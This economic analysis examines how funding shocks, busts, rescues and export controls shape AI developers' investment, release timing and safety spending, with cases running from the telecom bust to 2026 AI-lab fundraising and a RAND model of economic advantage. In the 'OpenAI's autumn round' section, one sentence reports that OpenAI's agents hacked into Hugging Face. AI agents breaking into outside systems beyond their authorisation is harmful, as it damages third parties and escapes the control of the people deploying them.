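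Chevalier (1995), in *Do LBO Supermarkets Charge More?*, found that prices rose after a supermarket chain's leveraged buyout if its local rivals also had heavy debts. A price cut is an investment in attracting customers whose later purchases repay the lost revenue, and a firm that might not survive has less reason to make it. Where the rivals were few and had little debt, prices fell and the indebted chain tended to leave the market. The theory of predation predicts this, because competitors with little debt can afford a price war, and when there are few of them, each gains a lot if the target closes.

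The supermarket evidence is limited because the chains' owners chose to take on debt. The buyouts were therefore not random shocks, and some chains may have planned to leave weak markets anyway.

In a 2010 study, Laurent Frésard found that American manufacturers with large cash reserves later gained market share from their rivals. Cash might only be a sign of good management, so he also looked at industries where a cut in import tariffs suddenly increased competition. Firms that had more cash when the tariffs fell did better afterwards, especially if their competitors had trouble raising money.

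An AI lab's cash reserves may therefore be useful before the lab spends them. A rival considering a price war would expect it to last longer, and a customer signing a three-year contract would worry less about the lab's survival. But supermarkets and manufacturers sell fairly stable products, whereas in AI a new model can change market shares within months, regardless of how much cash the firms hold.

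### The telecom bust

The telecom bust of 2000 to 2002 combined a new technology, expensive infrastructure and suppliers that financed their own customers. It began with a boom in fibre-optic cable after a 1996 law opened American telephone markets to new competitors. Dozens of companies borrowed to build networks, many of them relying on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T, calculated that it was doubling about once a year. Better equipment also multiplied how much data each fibre could carry, so the industry had far more capacity than it had planned. By 2002 most of the long-distance fibre in the United States carried no traffic.

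#### Who stopped investing

New companies that depended on borrowing failed first. Lucent, which made network equipment, had promised to lend its customers several billion dollars to buy its products. One customer, Winstar, was building wireless networks for offices. It filed for bankruptcy in April 2001, when Lucent refused to lend it more. Global Crossing, which owned undersea cables, filed in January 2002, and WorldCom filed that July in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history.

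Capital spending by American telecom companies fell by about half between 2000 and 2003. Local telephone companies such as Verizon and SBC also cut back, but they survived because their customers kept paying monthly bills.

The telecom industry had nothing comparable to AI safety work, but it did have a serious case of corner-cutting. WorldCom recorded billions of dollars of ordinary operating costs as investment, which made its profits look healthy while it needed investors' confidence. Managers at AT&T later said they had cut costs to match WorldCom's profit margins, not knowing the margins were false. In the race models, too, a false belief about a rival's strength can change what a competitor does.

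#### Who bought the assets

As in other fire sales, most natural buyers were short of money too, so outsiders got many of the bargains. Singapore Technologies Telemedia, a state-owned company, paid $250 million for 61.5 percent of Global Crossing, which had reported assets of more than $22 billion when it filed for bankruptcy. The Indian company VSNL bought an undersea network from Tyco for $130 million, a small fraction of what it had cost to build.

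Some American companies could also afford acquisitions. Level 3 was in difficulty itself, but it raised $500 million in July 2002 from Warren Buffett's company and two other investors, and acquired several competitors' networks over the following years. Local telephone companies made the last and largest acquisitions. SBC bought AT&T in 2005, and Verizon bought what remained of WorldCom in 2006. Both had been smaller players in long-distance service when the boom began.

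#### Who used the cheap capacity

The companies that gained most from cheap fibre had generally not paid to lay it. Google began buying unused fibre in about 2005, the year YouTube launched, and Netflix started streaming films in 2007. Cheap undersea capacity also helped Indian firms sell software services to customers in America and Europe.

Google first bought fibre three years after WorldCom's bankruptcy. AI chips have a shorter useful life than fibre, so a firm that wanted cheap chips after an AI bust would have to be ready to use them almost at once. This favours competitors that already have models to train and cash to spend.

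### OpenAI's "code red"

AI developers have had smaller shocks, but no bust on that scale. The best-known emergency at an AI lab began with a rival's product rather than a loss of funding. Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, and it outperformed OpenAI's models on many published tests. On December 1, Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. The company delayed advertising, shopping and health assistants, and a personal assistant called Pulse so that more staff could work on improving ChatGPT.

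OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, ten days later. Some employees had reportedly asked for more time to improve it. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, said the extra staff had helped, but that the model had been in development for months and the emergency was not why OpenAI released it that week. On the day of the release, Altman said Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI less than he had feared and that he expected the code red to end in January.

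A shortage of cash is an unlikely reason for OpenAI to have delayed advertising, because advertising brings in money. The delay was brief. The Straits Times reported that by the end of March 2026, after six weeks, ChatGPT's advertising trial had reached an annual revenue rate of $100 million.

OpenAI narrowed its range of products again that spring, when money was plentiful. On March 31, it announced its $122 billion funding round and confirmed plans to combine its chatbot, coding tool and web browser in one application. It had recently decided to drop Sora, its video generator. Cutting products is therefore weak evidence that a lab is in financial trouble.

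The code red's effect on safety work is unknown. OpenAI published safety test results with GPT-5.2, but it did not say how long it would have tested the model if Google had not released Gemini 3.

An earlier emergency at Google provides better evidence about safety. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Google's managers declared their own code red the following month. In January 2023, The New York Times reported that a company presentation included a proposal to "recalibrate" the level of risk Google would accept when releasing AI products. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March. Bloomberg later reported that some employees who had tested Bard thought it was not ready. Google was making tens of billions of dollars a year in profit, so a lack of money does not explain why it accepted more risk. Like the players in the safety race experiment, its managers seem to have reacted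 to a rival's latest move.

### Expensive debt at Oracle and CoreWeave

The clearest funding shocks in the AI industry hit companies that build data centres with borrowed money. In November 2025 CoreWeave cut its planned capital spending for the year from at least $20 billion to at most $14 billion. The immediate cause was a delay at a site that another company was building for it. Investors then worried about how CoreWeave would pay its debts. By mid-December its shares had fallen by more than half from their peak, and the price of insuring its debt had risen sharply.

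In January 2026, Nvidia bought $2 billion of shares in CoreWeave, one of its chip customers. A month later, CoreWeave said it would spend at least $30 billion in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025.

Oracle also responded to expensive debt by building more. In December 2025, when the price of insuring its debt against default was the highest since the 2008–2009 financial crisis, it increased its planned spending for the fiscal year from $35 billion to about $50 billion. In February it said it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion during 2026, about half of it from shares and related securities. The price of insuring its debt reached a new record that October.

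A simple model in which a higher cost of capital reduces investment would not have predicted either response. Both companies had signed contracts to provide computing power, and if they had stopped construction, they would have lost the revenue they needed to repay existing loans. They could also replace some of their borrowing with money from shareholders or suppliers. Nvidia supported CoreWeave, whereas Lucent withdrew support from Winstar. Circular financing can therefore postpone a bust for as long as the supplier has cash and is willing to use it, but the supplier loses more if the customer fails anyway.

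Neither company develops frontier models, so their finances affect safety only through the labs that rent from them. There is no public evidence that the companies' borrowing costs delayed a lab's model or reduced its testing.

### OpenAI's autumn round

OpenAI's funding round of 2026 came closer to a direct shock to a leading lab. OpenAI had been on track to list its shares that year. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Altman postponed the listing after OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and software. Nairametrics reports that the private fundraising followed this decision. A safety failure therefore probably helped push OpenAI towards private investors shortly before the market turned.

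OpenAI set its original target of $30 billion in September, with commitments due by October 30. The Nasdaq 100 fell 3.5 percent that day. One of OpenAI's backers said investors were keen on AI when the fundraising started, but the market turned sharply while it was under way, Asianet Newsable reported. The first $11 billion arrived by November 6. The total reached $15 billion about a week later, according to Interfax-Ukraine, and OpenAI expected more within weeks, including from wealthy individuals.

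The missing $15 billion would have covered about four months of OpenAI's operating losses at the third-quarter rate. The shock left OpenAI short of what was hoped for in September, but its new valuation was still 47 percent higher than in March.

#### A common shock or a lost contest for money

The lower valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic look mostly like a common shock rather than a sign that investors had turned against OpenAI in particular. CzechCrunch's *OpenAI zažilo nečekanou věc* describes a lukewarm response to OpenAI from some large investors in the same week that Anthropic published figures showing rapid growth, but Anthropic's expected value fell further. The Paypers (2026) reports that potential buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October and at $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion after a briefing later that month. This was a fall of at least 25 percent, compared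 with 11 percent for OpenAI.

Anthropic sold more shares than it had originally planned, while OpenAI struggled to reach a much smaller target. Both labs were approaching many of the same investors, so some of OpenAI's shortfall probably came from investors choosing Anthropic instead. Smaller competitors could still attract funding. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, was close to completing a $12 billion round in October, according to Nairametrics.

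#### Lower prices

OpenAI also cut the prices of its cheaper models. According to The Paypers, it told investors that the cuts had increased usage and that more were possible. It said this while still seeking commitments, so the cuts were not a response to the smaller round.

OpenAI's price cuts might still have been a response to the need for money. An indebted supermarket has a reason to raise prices because it needs cash now, but a young lab sells its shares on the promise of growth, so it may cut prices when it is looking for investors. OpenAI told investors that its revenue had reached an annual rate of $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year. But it may also have cut prices because its models had become cheaper to run, or to take customers from rivals. Outsiders cannot tell these motives apart without knowing what each answer costs OpenAI to produce.

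OpenAI credited its faster growth to a new model, GPT-6 Astra. It released the model before the round fell short, so the shortfall cannot have changed the release date, although the prospect of the round might have. There is no public evidence that OpenAI cancelled computing orders or reduced safety work because of the smaller round, but it would be early to see such effects because labs order computing power far ahead.

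### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, 2026, above its announced range of $70 to $78. The shares opened the next day at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. The listing raised $81.3 billion, and the company planned to sell another $26 billion of shares privately to buyers including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic's seven founders sold more than 23 million of the shares in the listing, so about $1.9 billion of the $81.3 billion went to them rather than to the company.

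The rise in the share price on the first day brought Anthropic no extra money. If it had sold its 956 million shares at the closing price, it would have raised about $13.5 billion more. The higher price would help only if the company sold more shares later.

After technology shares fell sharply on November 5, potential investors discussed valuations of $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, and some considered $1.1 trillion. The final valuation at listing, about $1.5 trillion, was well above those figures but a quarter below the highest estimates from early October. A lab that had based its plans on the October estimates would have had less money than it expected, even after the largest listing in history.

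The same investors could also lose confidence in one part of the industry and gain it in another. Brad Gerstner, who runs Altimeter Capital, an investment firm, said the firm had reduced its holdings in AI infrastructure but had asked for $5 billion of Anthropic's shares. If many investors did the same, a lab could become richer while the companies that built its data centres found it harder to raise money. The lab might then have to pay for more of the construction itself.

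#### What Anthropic promised to do with its position

At the opening ceremony, Amodei said Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems for "as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe. He added that the listing had strengthened the company's finances and its resolve. This is consistent with the budget example, where a richer developer spends more on safety. But by the same reasoning, financial trouble would make waiting harder, and in the models where safety reduces performance, extra money can increase the danger.

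By early December, too little time had passed to test the promise. A real test would come if a competitor released a better model while Anthropic was still checking its own, and shareholders could see the daily cost of the delay in the share price.

The effect on OpenAI was also unclear. Before the listing, Anthropic competed with OpenAI for investors' money. Afterwards, Anthropic's success could make it easier for OpenAI to list its own shares, which it hoped to do in 2027. SpaceX, which owns xAI, gave reason for caution. Its shares went on sale at $135 in June and rose above $200, then fell to about $108 before recovering to near their original price.

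### Funding shocks and product shocks

The table sets out what is known about each episode up to early December 2026.

| Episode | First cause | Investment | Release timing | Safety work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | Rival's product | Moved staff to chatbots | Bard released within four months | Reports of greater tolerance for risk | Google stayed in the race |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | Rival's product | Moved staff to ChatGPT | New model in ten days, though already planned | Tests published, effect unknown | Advertising resumed within months |
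| CoreWeave, 2025–26 | Construction delay, then investors' doubts | Fell, then doubled | Not applicable | No evidence | Nvidia bought shares |
| Oracle, 2025–26 | Expensive debt | Rose | Not applicable | No evidence | Debt still expensive in October |
| OpenAI, autumn 2026 | Market slump and competition for investors | No known cuts | No known change | No evidence | $15 billion raised by mid-November |
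| Anthropic, November 2026 | Successful listing | More money available | No known change | Promise to take the time needed | Too early to judge |

All the known changes in release plans followed a rival's product. This fits the safety race experiment, but it may partly reflect what outsiders can see. A product launch has a public date, and journalists ask what prompted it. A lab that quietly shortened its testing to save money would leave no such public record. The effect of a funding shock could also take a year or more to appear.

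A rival's product can also cause a funding shock, as when a cheap model from DeepSeek set off a fall in American technology shares in January 2025. A lab that hurried after such an event could be responding to the model, the share prices or both. To separate these causes, researchers would need to know when each lab finished training its model, when it began safety testing and what release date it had planned before the news. They could then compare labs that faced the same new competitor but had different amounts of cash. If the labs with less cash shortened their testing more, money would be part of the explanation.

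## How governments finance, rescue and restrict AI developers

Nvidia could support CoreWeave because it had spare cash. When Nvidia is in trouble, few private investors are large enough to help. In November 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after revelations about his private life that also raised security questions. Nvidia's shares lost 23 percent in the week to November 20, their worst week since 2008, according to the Hindustan Times article *Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO*. President Trump pressed the board to reinstate Huang, and it did on November 23.

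Governments can lend to developers, buy their shares, give them contracts or cut off a foreign rival's supplies. These actions change a developer's budget, its cost of capital or the prize for winning, much as a market shock does. But a government chooses to act, so firms can try to predict its decision or lobby for the one they want.

### When a state steps in

A government deciding on a rescue weighs its cost against the damage a failure would do. Nvidia was an easy case because the potential damage was large and Trump's intervention cost the Treasury nothing. Nvidia had backed its customers with $55 billion of equity investments and $111.3 billion of guarantees, so a loss of confidence in it threatened many other companies. It also made up 8 percent of the S&P 500, the main index of American shares, in October, according to Common Dreams' *Too Big to Fail* (2026). The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s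 board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang’s backers* reports that Trump's intervention included joining a board meeting by phone.

The case for rescuing a single lab is weaker if another firm can take over its chips and staff. Eastmoney's *白宫高官给AI市场“灭火”* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, made this argument in early November, saying that cash-rich firms already owned shares and debt in the weaker ones and could buy or fund any that got into trouble. A takeover would keep the lab's technology in the country, and it could also reduce the risk of disaster in models where that risk rises with the number of competitors. But Hassett's argument is weaker when a shock hits the whole industry rather than one firm, because the likely buyers are then losing money too, partly on their stakes in the firms that need help.

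In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer use the term "covert bailout" for government support that doesn't look like a rescue, such as looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition. Their examples include a bill to speed up data centre construction, which the Senate passed in November, and a White House request that agencies limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. Faster permits could also serve ordinary economic aims, so the timing alone does not prove that Congress meant to rescue anyone. But such measures raise the expected profit from a data centre without appearing in the budget as a subsidy.

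A rescue works only if it deals with the cause of the shock. Huang's return removed doubts about who would run Nvidia, but investors also doubted that spending on AI would pay off. The rally after his return lasted one day, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis described by Gettys in *Inflation surge leaves Trump's market rescue plan with nowhere to turn*. Inflation of 3.8 percent also made it hard for the Federal Reserve to help by cutting interest rates.

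### A model of economic advantage between states

A state loses more by letting its AI developers fail if another state could then take a lasting lead. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for RAND, an American research organisation, models how such a lead might arise. In the model, a leading economy and a following economy both have AI that can do any work a person can. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if its early gains reinforce themselves and the follower can no longer restore the balance by changing its policies.

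The model tracks the gaps between the two economies in technology (T), deployment (D), hardware (H), capital (K) and income (Y). Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means that the economies are level and 1 means that the leader has about 2.7 times as much. In simplified notation, the yearly changes in the first three gaps are

Change in T = a + λ₁T + β × min(D, H)

Change in D = b + λ₂D + ρT − τ × max(D − H, 0)

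Change in H = c + λ₃H + μY

The terms a, b and c represent a temporary head start. Each λ shows how a gap changes by itself, and is negative if the follower catches up by copying or investing. λ₁ is positive if better AI helps the leader build better AI. β measures how much an economy learns from using AI, ρ how strongly better technology encourages wider use, τ how strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment, and μ how strongly higher income leads to more hardware.

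The income gap is

Y = αK + (1 − α)(T + D)

Here α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. When hardware is binding, meaning firms want to run more AI than their hardware allows, H replaces D in the formula.

If capital adjusts fast, investment responds at once to better technology, and Y equals T + D if capital costs the same in both economies. If capital adjusts slowly, K moves towards Y by only 7 to 12 percent of the difference each year. The table shows when the gaps widen after the head start ends, assuming that λ₁ is negative.

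| | Enough hardware | Binding hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fast capital | If βρ > λ₁λ₂ | If βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ) |
| Slow capital | Same condition, but income diverges more slowly | If income, hardware and technology reinforce each other strongly enough |

When there is enough hardware, the leader can pull away because using AI improves it and better AI is used more widely. A chip shortage does not necessarily protect the follower, because the leader can still pull away by spending its extra income on more hardware. If λ₁ is positive, the technology gap widens even without these effects.

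#### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The economies converged in about 21 percent of the runs. In about 51 percent, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and in the rest the gap widened more slowly. Lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 46 to 62 percent with fast capital and from 39 to 58 percent with slow capital. It barely changed the share of runs that converged.

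These percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on the values Sytsma chose for λ₁, which is positive when technology reinforces itself. Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five runs in eight assumed self-reinforcing technology from the start. Those runs accounted for 1,942 of the 2,024 that produced a hundredfold gap. Only about one in 18 of the runs without a positive λ₁ produced a gap that large, nearly all of them because income paid for more hardware. The model also leaves out accidents and loss of control, so it cannot be used to weigh an economic lead against the danger of racing for it.

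#### Intervening early

Sytsma then tested policies a follower could adopt once the leader's income was five times its own. "Denial" means restricting the leader's access to advanced chips and making it harder for the leader to expand its hardware. "Containment" means limiting the use of the leader's AI in other countries. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap in runs that would otherwise have produced one.

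| Follower's policy | Self-reinforcing technology | No self-reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

The follower's intervention generally worked best while the gap was small. With self-reinforcing technology, strong denial succeeded about a quarter of the time if it came early, but its success rate fell quickly with delay. Without self-reinforcement, strong denial worked almost as well later, so timing mattered mainly for weaker policies.

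### If reinvestment stops

Sytsma's model holds savings rates and μ fixed, so it cannot explain why investors would lose confidence and stop funding AI. One can still impose a crash by temporarily reducing μ.

Suppose capital is fast, hardware is binding, λ₁ is −0.1, λ₃ is −0.15, β is 0.8 and μ is 0.05, all within Sytsma's ranges. The leader starts with a technology gap of 0.8 and a hardware gap of 0.2, so its income is 2.7 times the follower's. Without a crash, the leader is 15 times as rich as the follower after ten years. If a crash stops reinvestment for the first two years, the leader is only 8 times as rich. The two-year pause sets the leader back by about 2.7 years because its hardware lead shrinks in the meantime and has to be rebuilt.

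In this example, the gap still widens once investment resumes. It would close only if μ fell below about 0.017 and stayed there. If λ₁ were positive, even a permanent halt to reinvestment would not close it.

Because μ applies to both economies, this example describes a crash that hits both. The crash helps the follower because the leader's extra income no longer buys extra hardware. A crash in the leader's economy alone would help the follower more, but the model tracks only gaps, so it cannot show how much more.

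A higher cost of capital has a milder effect when hardware is plentiful. If the leader's annual cost of capital, including depreciation, rises from 15 to 18 percent and the follower's doesn't change, the leader's relative income falls by about 7.5 percent. Expensive capital would therefore hurt the leader most if it also slowed purchases of already scarce hardware.

### Whether China would gain from an American crash

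Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China could gain in the long term if American AI finance collapsed. American firms would raise prices, cut staff and turn to defence contracts. Chinese developers, which have both state and private funding and offer cheaper open models, could then win customers in developing countries. Once those customers had built their services around Chinese systems, switching back would be expensive.

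Chatham House thought a crash might come because language models seemed to be reaching a plateau and their developers had no clear route to profit. Models have improved rapidly since, but doubts about profits and worries about debt did contribute to the slump of 2026. The argument about prices does not depend on a plateau, because an American lab short of cash might have to charge more however capable its models were.

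*The asymmetric fallout*, an opinion article in the Indian magazine The Week, gives two reasons to doubt that China would gain an advantage from a crash. American military programmes are planned over much longer periods than those in which share prices rise and fall, so the systems that matter most for hard power would survive. China also depends on foreign technology for computing power, which could become harder to obtain if a crash left fewer and more cautious chip suppliers.

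The military argument is plausible for systems already in use. But Chatham House notes that the Pentagon has awarded AI contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. If one of those labs cut its research, the armed forces might keep their current software but get worse upgrades.

#### The slump in Chinese shares

Chinese AI shares fell first in 2026, although both articles assume that state funding protects Chinese AI from the worst of a market crash. By late October, the STAR50, an index of Shanghai technology companies with many AI and chip firms, was about 40 percent below the peak it had reached less than four months earlier. Geo News' *AI bubble bursts in China as STAR50 Index plunges 40%* (2026) reports that the fall wiped out roughly $480 billion. International Business Times' *China's AI Bubble Has Already Burst* reports that the Nasdaq Composite, a broad American index, was then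 only about 6 percent below its record.

Chinese AI developers are more exposed to share prices than the idea of state-funded AI suggests. Leonid Mironov, a portfolio manager at Gavekal Capital, calls equities "the default source" of funding for China's AI firms in The Business Times' *Chinese stocks turn biggest losers as global AI trade stumbles*. He expected fundraising to become difficult if share prices stayed weak for more than six months. Low prices might win these firms customers abroad, but they also make it harder to pay for better models. The Week's *Why China’s AI bubble is bursting* reports that many Chinese labs give their models away and charge for computing power, and that the resulting competition has raised doubts about revenue.

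The slump better supports the warning about foreign technology. Traders blamed high valuations, tax bills and the threat that the United States or other countries would ban Chinese equipment from their data centres. Two makers of optical parts for data centres lost about 60 percent of their value, partly because of this threat. American limits on China's access to advanced chips had also led investors to question the valuations of AI firms, according to Mint's *China Spurs Biggest Stock Gain Since 2024 on Rare Midday Vow*.

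#### Beijing's response

The Chinese government responded mainly through the "national team", a loose group of state-backed investors. The Irish Times' *China mobilises ‘national team’ to boost its stock market* (2026) says the team's most important function is to signal the government's intentions, since small investors account for about 60 percent of daily trading. The team also sells shares when the government thinks the market has risen too far.

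In July, a fund that tracks the STAR50 received a record 13.8 billion yuan in one day. Traders suspected state buying, according to The Straits Times' *China unleashes broad state support to halt tech stock selloff*. The index rose 11 percent the next day, but the recovery did not last. In one week of October, 128.7 billion yuan ($19 billion) flowed into nine funds that the national team often buys. This was about 4 percent of the value the STAR50 had lost, and most of the funds' purchases supported larger companies outside the index.

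Those funds took in a one-day record of 90 billion yuan on November 20. The Business Times' *China’s record state fund rescue masks deepening investor gloom* reports that an index of small companies had still fallen 14 percent that week. A week later China's cabinet promised a larger role for the national team, and the STAR50 jumped 15 percent. If the index had been 40 percent below its peak, that rise would still leave it 31 percent below.

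Government purchases of existing shares help a developer only if the higher price lets it sell new shares or borrow more easily. Chinese companies were still on course to raise 299 billion yuan through mainland listings in 2026, up from 173 billion in 2025, according to City News Service's *Chinese Stocks Rally on Renewed Reassurances of Government Stabilization Support*. That total includes large listings from the summer, so it is weak evidence of how easily a Chinese lab could raise money in December.

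By then the slump had spread. On November 25 the Nasdaq 100 was briefly 20 percent below its October record, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). The events of 2026 suggest that an American crash would hit Chinese developers at a bad time, but because the slump spread, they do not show what would happen if American AI finance collapsed while China's stayed healthy. China would gain from an American crash only if its government replaced lost funds faster than Washington did and its labs could buy enough chips with the money.

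### How expected rescues encourage larger bets

Firms that hope to be rescued may take more risk long before they need help, because somebody else would bear part of the loss. Economists call this moral hazard.

The data centre described earlier costs 100, of which its owners put in 40 and borrow 60. It has an even chance of being worth 180 or 20. If lenders expect no rescue, they will demand a promised repayment of 100, because they will get back only 20 if the project fails. The owners then break even on average. If lenders are certain that the government will repay them, they will accept a promise of 60. The owners' average gain rises to 20, which equals the taxpayers' average loss.

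If the project is instead worth either 160 or nothing, and 80 on average, nobody should build it, because it costs 100. Without a rescue, lenders would demand a repayment of 120 and the owners would refuse. With a certain rescue, lenders again accept 60, and the owners receive 50 on average for the 40 they invest. They build the data centre, and taxpayers lose 30 on average.

In a race, this cheap money also puts pressure on rivals, because a firm that lenders consider too important to fail can borrow more and build sooner. Its competitors have to match it or fall behind, and they have a reason to become important enough to be rescued themselves. Public support could therefore add to the overbuilding that results from firms trying to take business from each other.

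#### Whether lenders expected help

Lenders showed little sign of expecting the American government to rescue every company. CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yielded almost 18 percent in late November, CNA reported. A company would pay far less if lenders expected the government to back its debts. They might still expect help for Nvidia or the largest labs. Critics described Huang's return as the first government bailout of the AI industry, according to Common Dreams. "Bailout" is an exaggeration, since the government spent nothing, but the episode showed that the White House would act to stop a fall in Nvidia's shares.

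Other officials have tried to rule out a rescue. On October 29, Democrats in the House of Representatives introduced a resolution against emergency loans or new capital for insolvent AI firms. Senator Adam Schiff planned a similar one in the Senate, according to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026). The House resolution would not have the force of law, and even a legal ban would be hard to keep. Suppose a rescue costs 40 and a failure would cost the economy 70. A government that had promised never to pay would be 30 better off breaking its promise, and lenders know this in advance.

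Rivalry between states further weakens a government's promise not to rescue AI developers. If the US government expects China to rescue its own developers, letting an American lab fail would also mean losing ground to China. The Chinese government can reason the same way. Both governments could then support firms that they would have let fail without the rivalry.

A government can reduce moral hazard by saving the useful parts of a company without saving its owners. It could take over the data centres and keep the staff while shareholders lose everything and lenders take a loss. The House resolution, which calls for help for workers and others harmed by a crash, partly follows this approach. However, owners must believe the government would let them lose their money, which is harder to believe when some of them would be powerful companies or the government itself.

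OpenAI and the Trump administration have discussed a government stake in the company since 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. The shares could go into a fund that pays citizens directly. The public would gain if OpenAI did well, but the government would lose money if it let the company fail. A stake would therefore make a later rescue more likely, unless the government commits in advance to treating its shares like any other shareholder's.

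### The race as an argument for public money

A firm that presents its own spending as part of a national race gives the state a reason to share the cost. It is hard to prove that firms do this deliberately, because a company can sincerely believe that its success serves the country. Senator Elizabeth Warren made a related accusation in November 2025, writing that OpenAI might be tying itself to the government and the economy so that Washington would have to rescue it (FedScoop, *Warren wants Trump White House to promise it won't bail out OpenAI*).

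She cited a letter in which OpenAI asked the White House to support the supply of AI hardware through tax credits, grants, loans and loan guarantees. OpenAI's finance chief had also suggested that the government could "backstop" the company's investments in data centres, then withdrew the remark. Altman said that the government should not bail out AI companies and that the market would deal with OpenAI if it made bad bets.

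OpenAI argues that public support would expand industrial capacity and make supply chains more resilient. This argument can be consistent with Altman's position, because a tax credit for any factory that makes electrical equipment helps OpenAI, its rivals and other industries, whereas a guarantee of OpenAI's debts mainly helps its owners and lenders. Warren accepts tax credits and loan guarantees as tools for critical industries, provided that taxpayers do not carry the risk while investors keep the profit.

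Trump has said that the United States must stay ahead of China, and an American lead could bring military and economic benefits that a lab's shareholders would not pay for. The Straits Times notes that higher AI share prices could help Chinese companies raise the money they need to compete with the United States. Either government could overpay for the benefits of a lead, even if they are real, particularly if its subsidy prompts the other to spend more.

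A policy's details are better evidence of its purpose than the rhetoric around it. If a government pays for power lines or chip factories, they remain useful even if a lab fails. Raising the price of a lab's existing shares does much less for national capacity. A government worried about security could also require safety tests or protection against theft in return for its money. A crash would be a good time to set such conditions, because a lab that needed cash would find them hard to refuse.

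### Cutting off a rival's computing power

A state that wants to widen its lead can weaken a rival instead of helping its own firms. Chinese developers used to rent advanced Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, many in Southeast Asia. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. HeadTopics' *Trump Orders Nvidia Board to Reinstate Jensen Huang as CEO* argues that the rule gives Washington an effective veto over Chinese AI training.

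That claim is too strong, because Chinese labs can still use chips they already own and chips made in China. But these would be a poor substitute for now. HeadTopics cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that Nvidia supplies nearly two-thirds of the world's AI chips and China's Huawei only 3 percent.

Moonshot, the Chinese lab that makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times in November. The estimate may reflect the lab's plans, but a company that hopes to change a rule has a reason to stress the harm. The estimate also assumes a complete loss of access, while the rule allows for licences.

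#### How the shock works

For Moonshot, the rule resembles a sharp rise in the cost of effort. In the simple contest, where the leader's cost is 1, raising the follower's cost from 2 to 4 cuts the follower's effort from 11.1 to 4. The leader's effort also falls, from 22.2 to 16. American labs might not reduce their effort in practice, since they also compete with each other. HeadTopics expects them to rent the capacity that Chinese companies give up, which would speed them up.

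The hardware gap matters more in Sytsma's model. There, a follower uses denial policies against a leader, whereas the American rule is a leader's attempt to hold back a follower. In the earlier example, a rule that removed a fifth of the follower's hardware would raise the hardware gap from 0.2 to about 0.42. The leader would then learn more from its wider use of AI, and the income gap would eventually be as large as if the leader had started more than four years further ahead. The effect would be smaller if the rule led China to build its own chips faster. Chatham House warns that export restrictions can encourage a rival's research in this way.

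The safety models predict different effects from such a rule. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a larger lead makes the leader more careful, but in the example with fixed budgets, the poorer firm spends less on safety to keep up. A restriction could therefore make the American labs safer but a Chinese success more dangerous. Which effect matters more depends on how likely the restricted lab is to win.

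Restrictions also cause financial shocks. Investors sold shares in Chinese equipment makers when an American ban merely looked likely. A lab that expects to lose access to computing power may rent as much as it can beforehand and hurry its training runs, so an announced rule can speed up a rival for a few months before slowing it down. Unlike a market crash, a restriction is imposed by a known government, so the targeted state may retaliate or take preventive action.

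### What a crash would do to regulation and safety funding

People who want tighter limits on AI disagree about whether a crash would help them. Some hope it would open a brief chance to pass strict laws, because AI companies would have less money for lobbying, their executives would be busy saving their businesses, and politicians would have less reason to please them. Artists, environmentalists, workers and campaigners against deepfakes already have complaints about the industry. Together they might win limits on computing power, stronger product liability, or rules on the use of personal data and creative work.

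Others worry that a crash would instead make AI look like a fad. People who had warned about powerful systems would seem to have believed the industry's publicity, and legislators would turn to more urgent problems. Even those who hope a crash would create a chance to regulate expect a sceptical public to support rules against familiar harms more readily than rules about artificial general intelligence.

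Safety groups could lose funding at the same time, because some of their largest donors hold shares in AI companies. Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, half of it in AI shares, and gives away 5 percent of its wealth each year. If the AI shares fall by 60 percent and its other investments by 20 percent, its wealth drops to $6 billion and its annual grants from $500 million to $300 million. A crash might also slow AI development and leave more time for safety research, but researchers would have less money to do it.

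In 2026, voters turned against AI before the worst of the slump. Democrats did well in the midterm elections, and many local ballots included measures to restrict data centres. An analyst quoted in The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026) said the results had "really turned the tide" for technology shares. The prospect of regulation helped cause this slump, so the case does not show that slumps lead to regulation.

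The federal government loosened some rules as shares fell. The request to limit cybersecurity liability came on November 12, and the Senate passed the data centre bill later that month. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer suspect that the industry's allies hurried to act before a new Democratic majority took its seats in January. A crash can thus increase pressure both to help AI companies and to restrain them, and the companies can cite lost jobs and savings as reasons to delay new rules.

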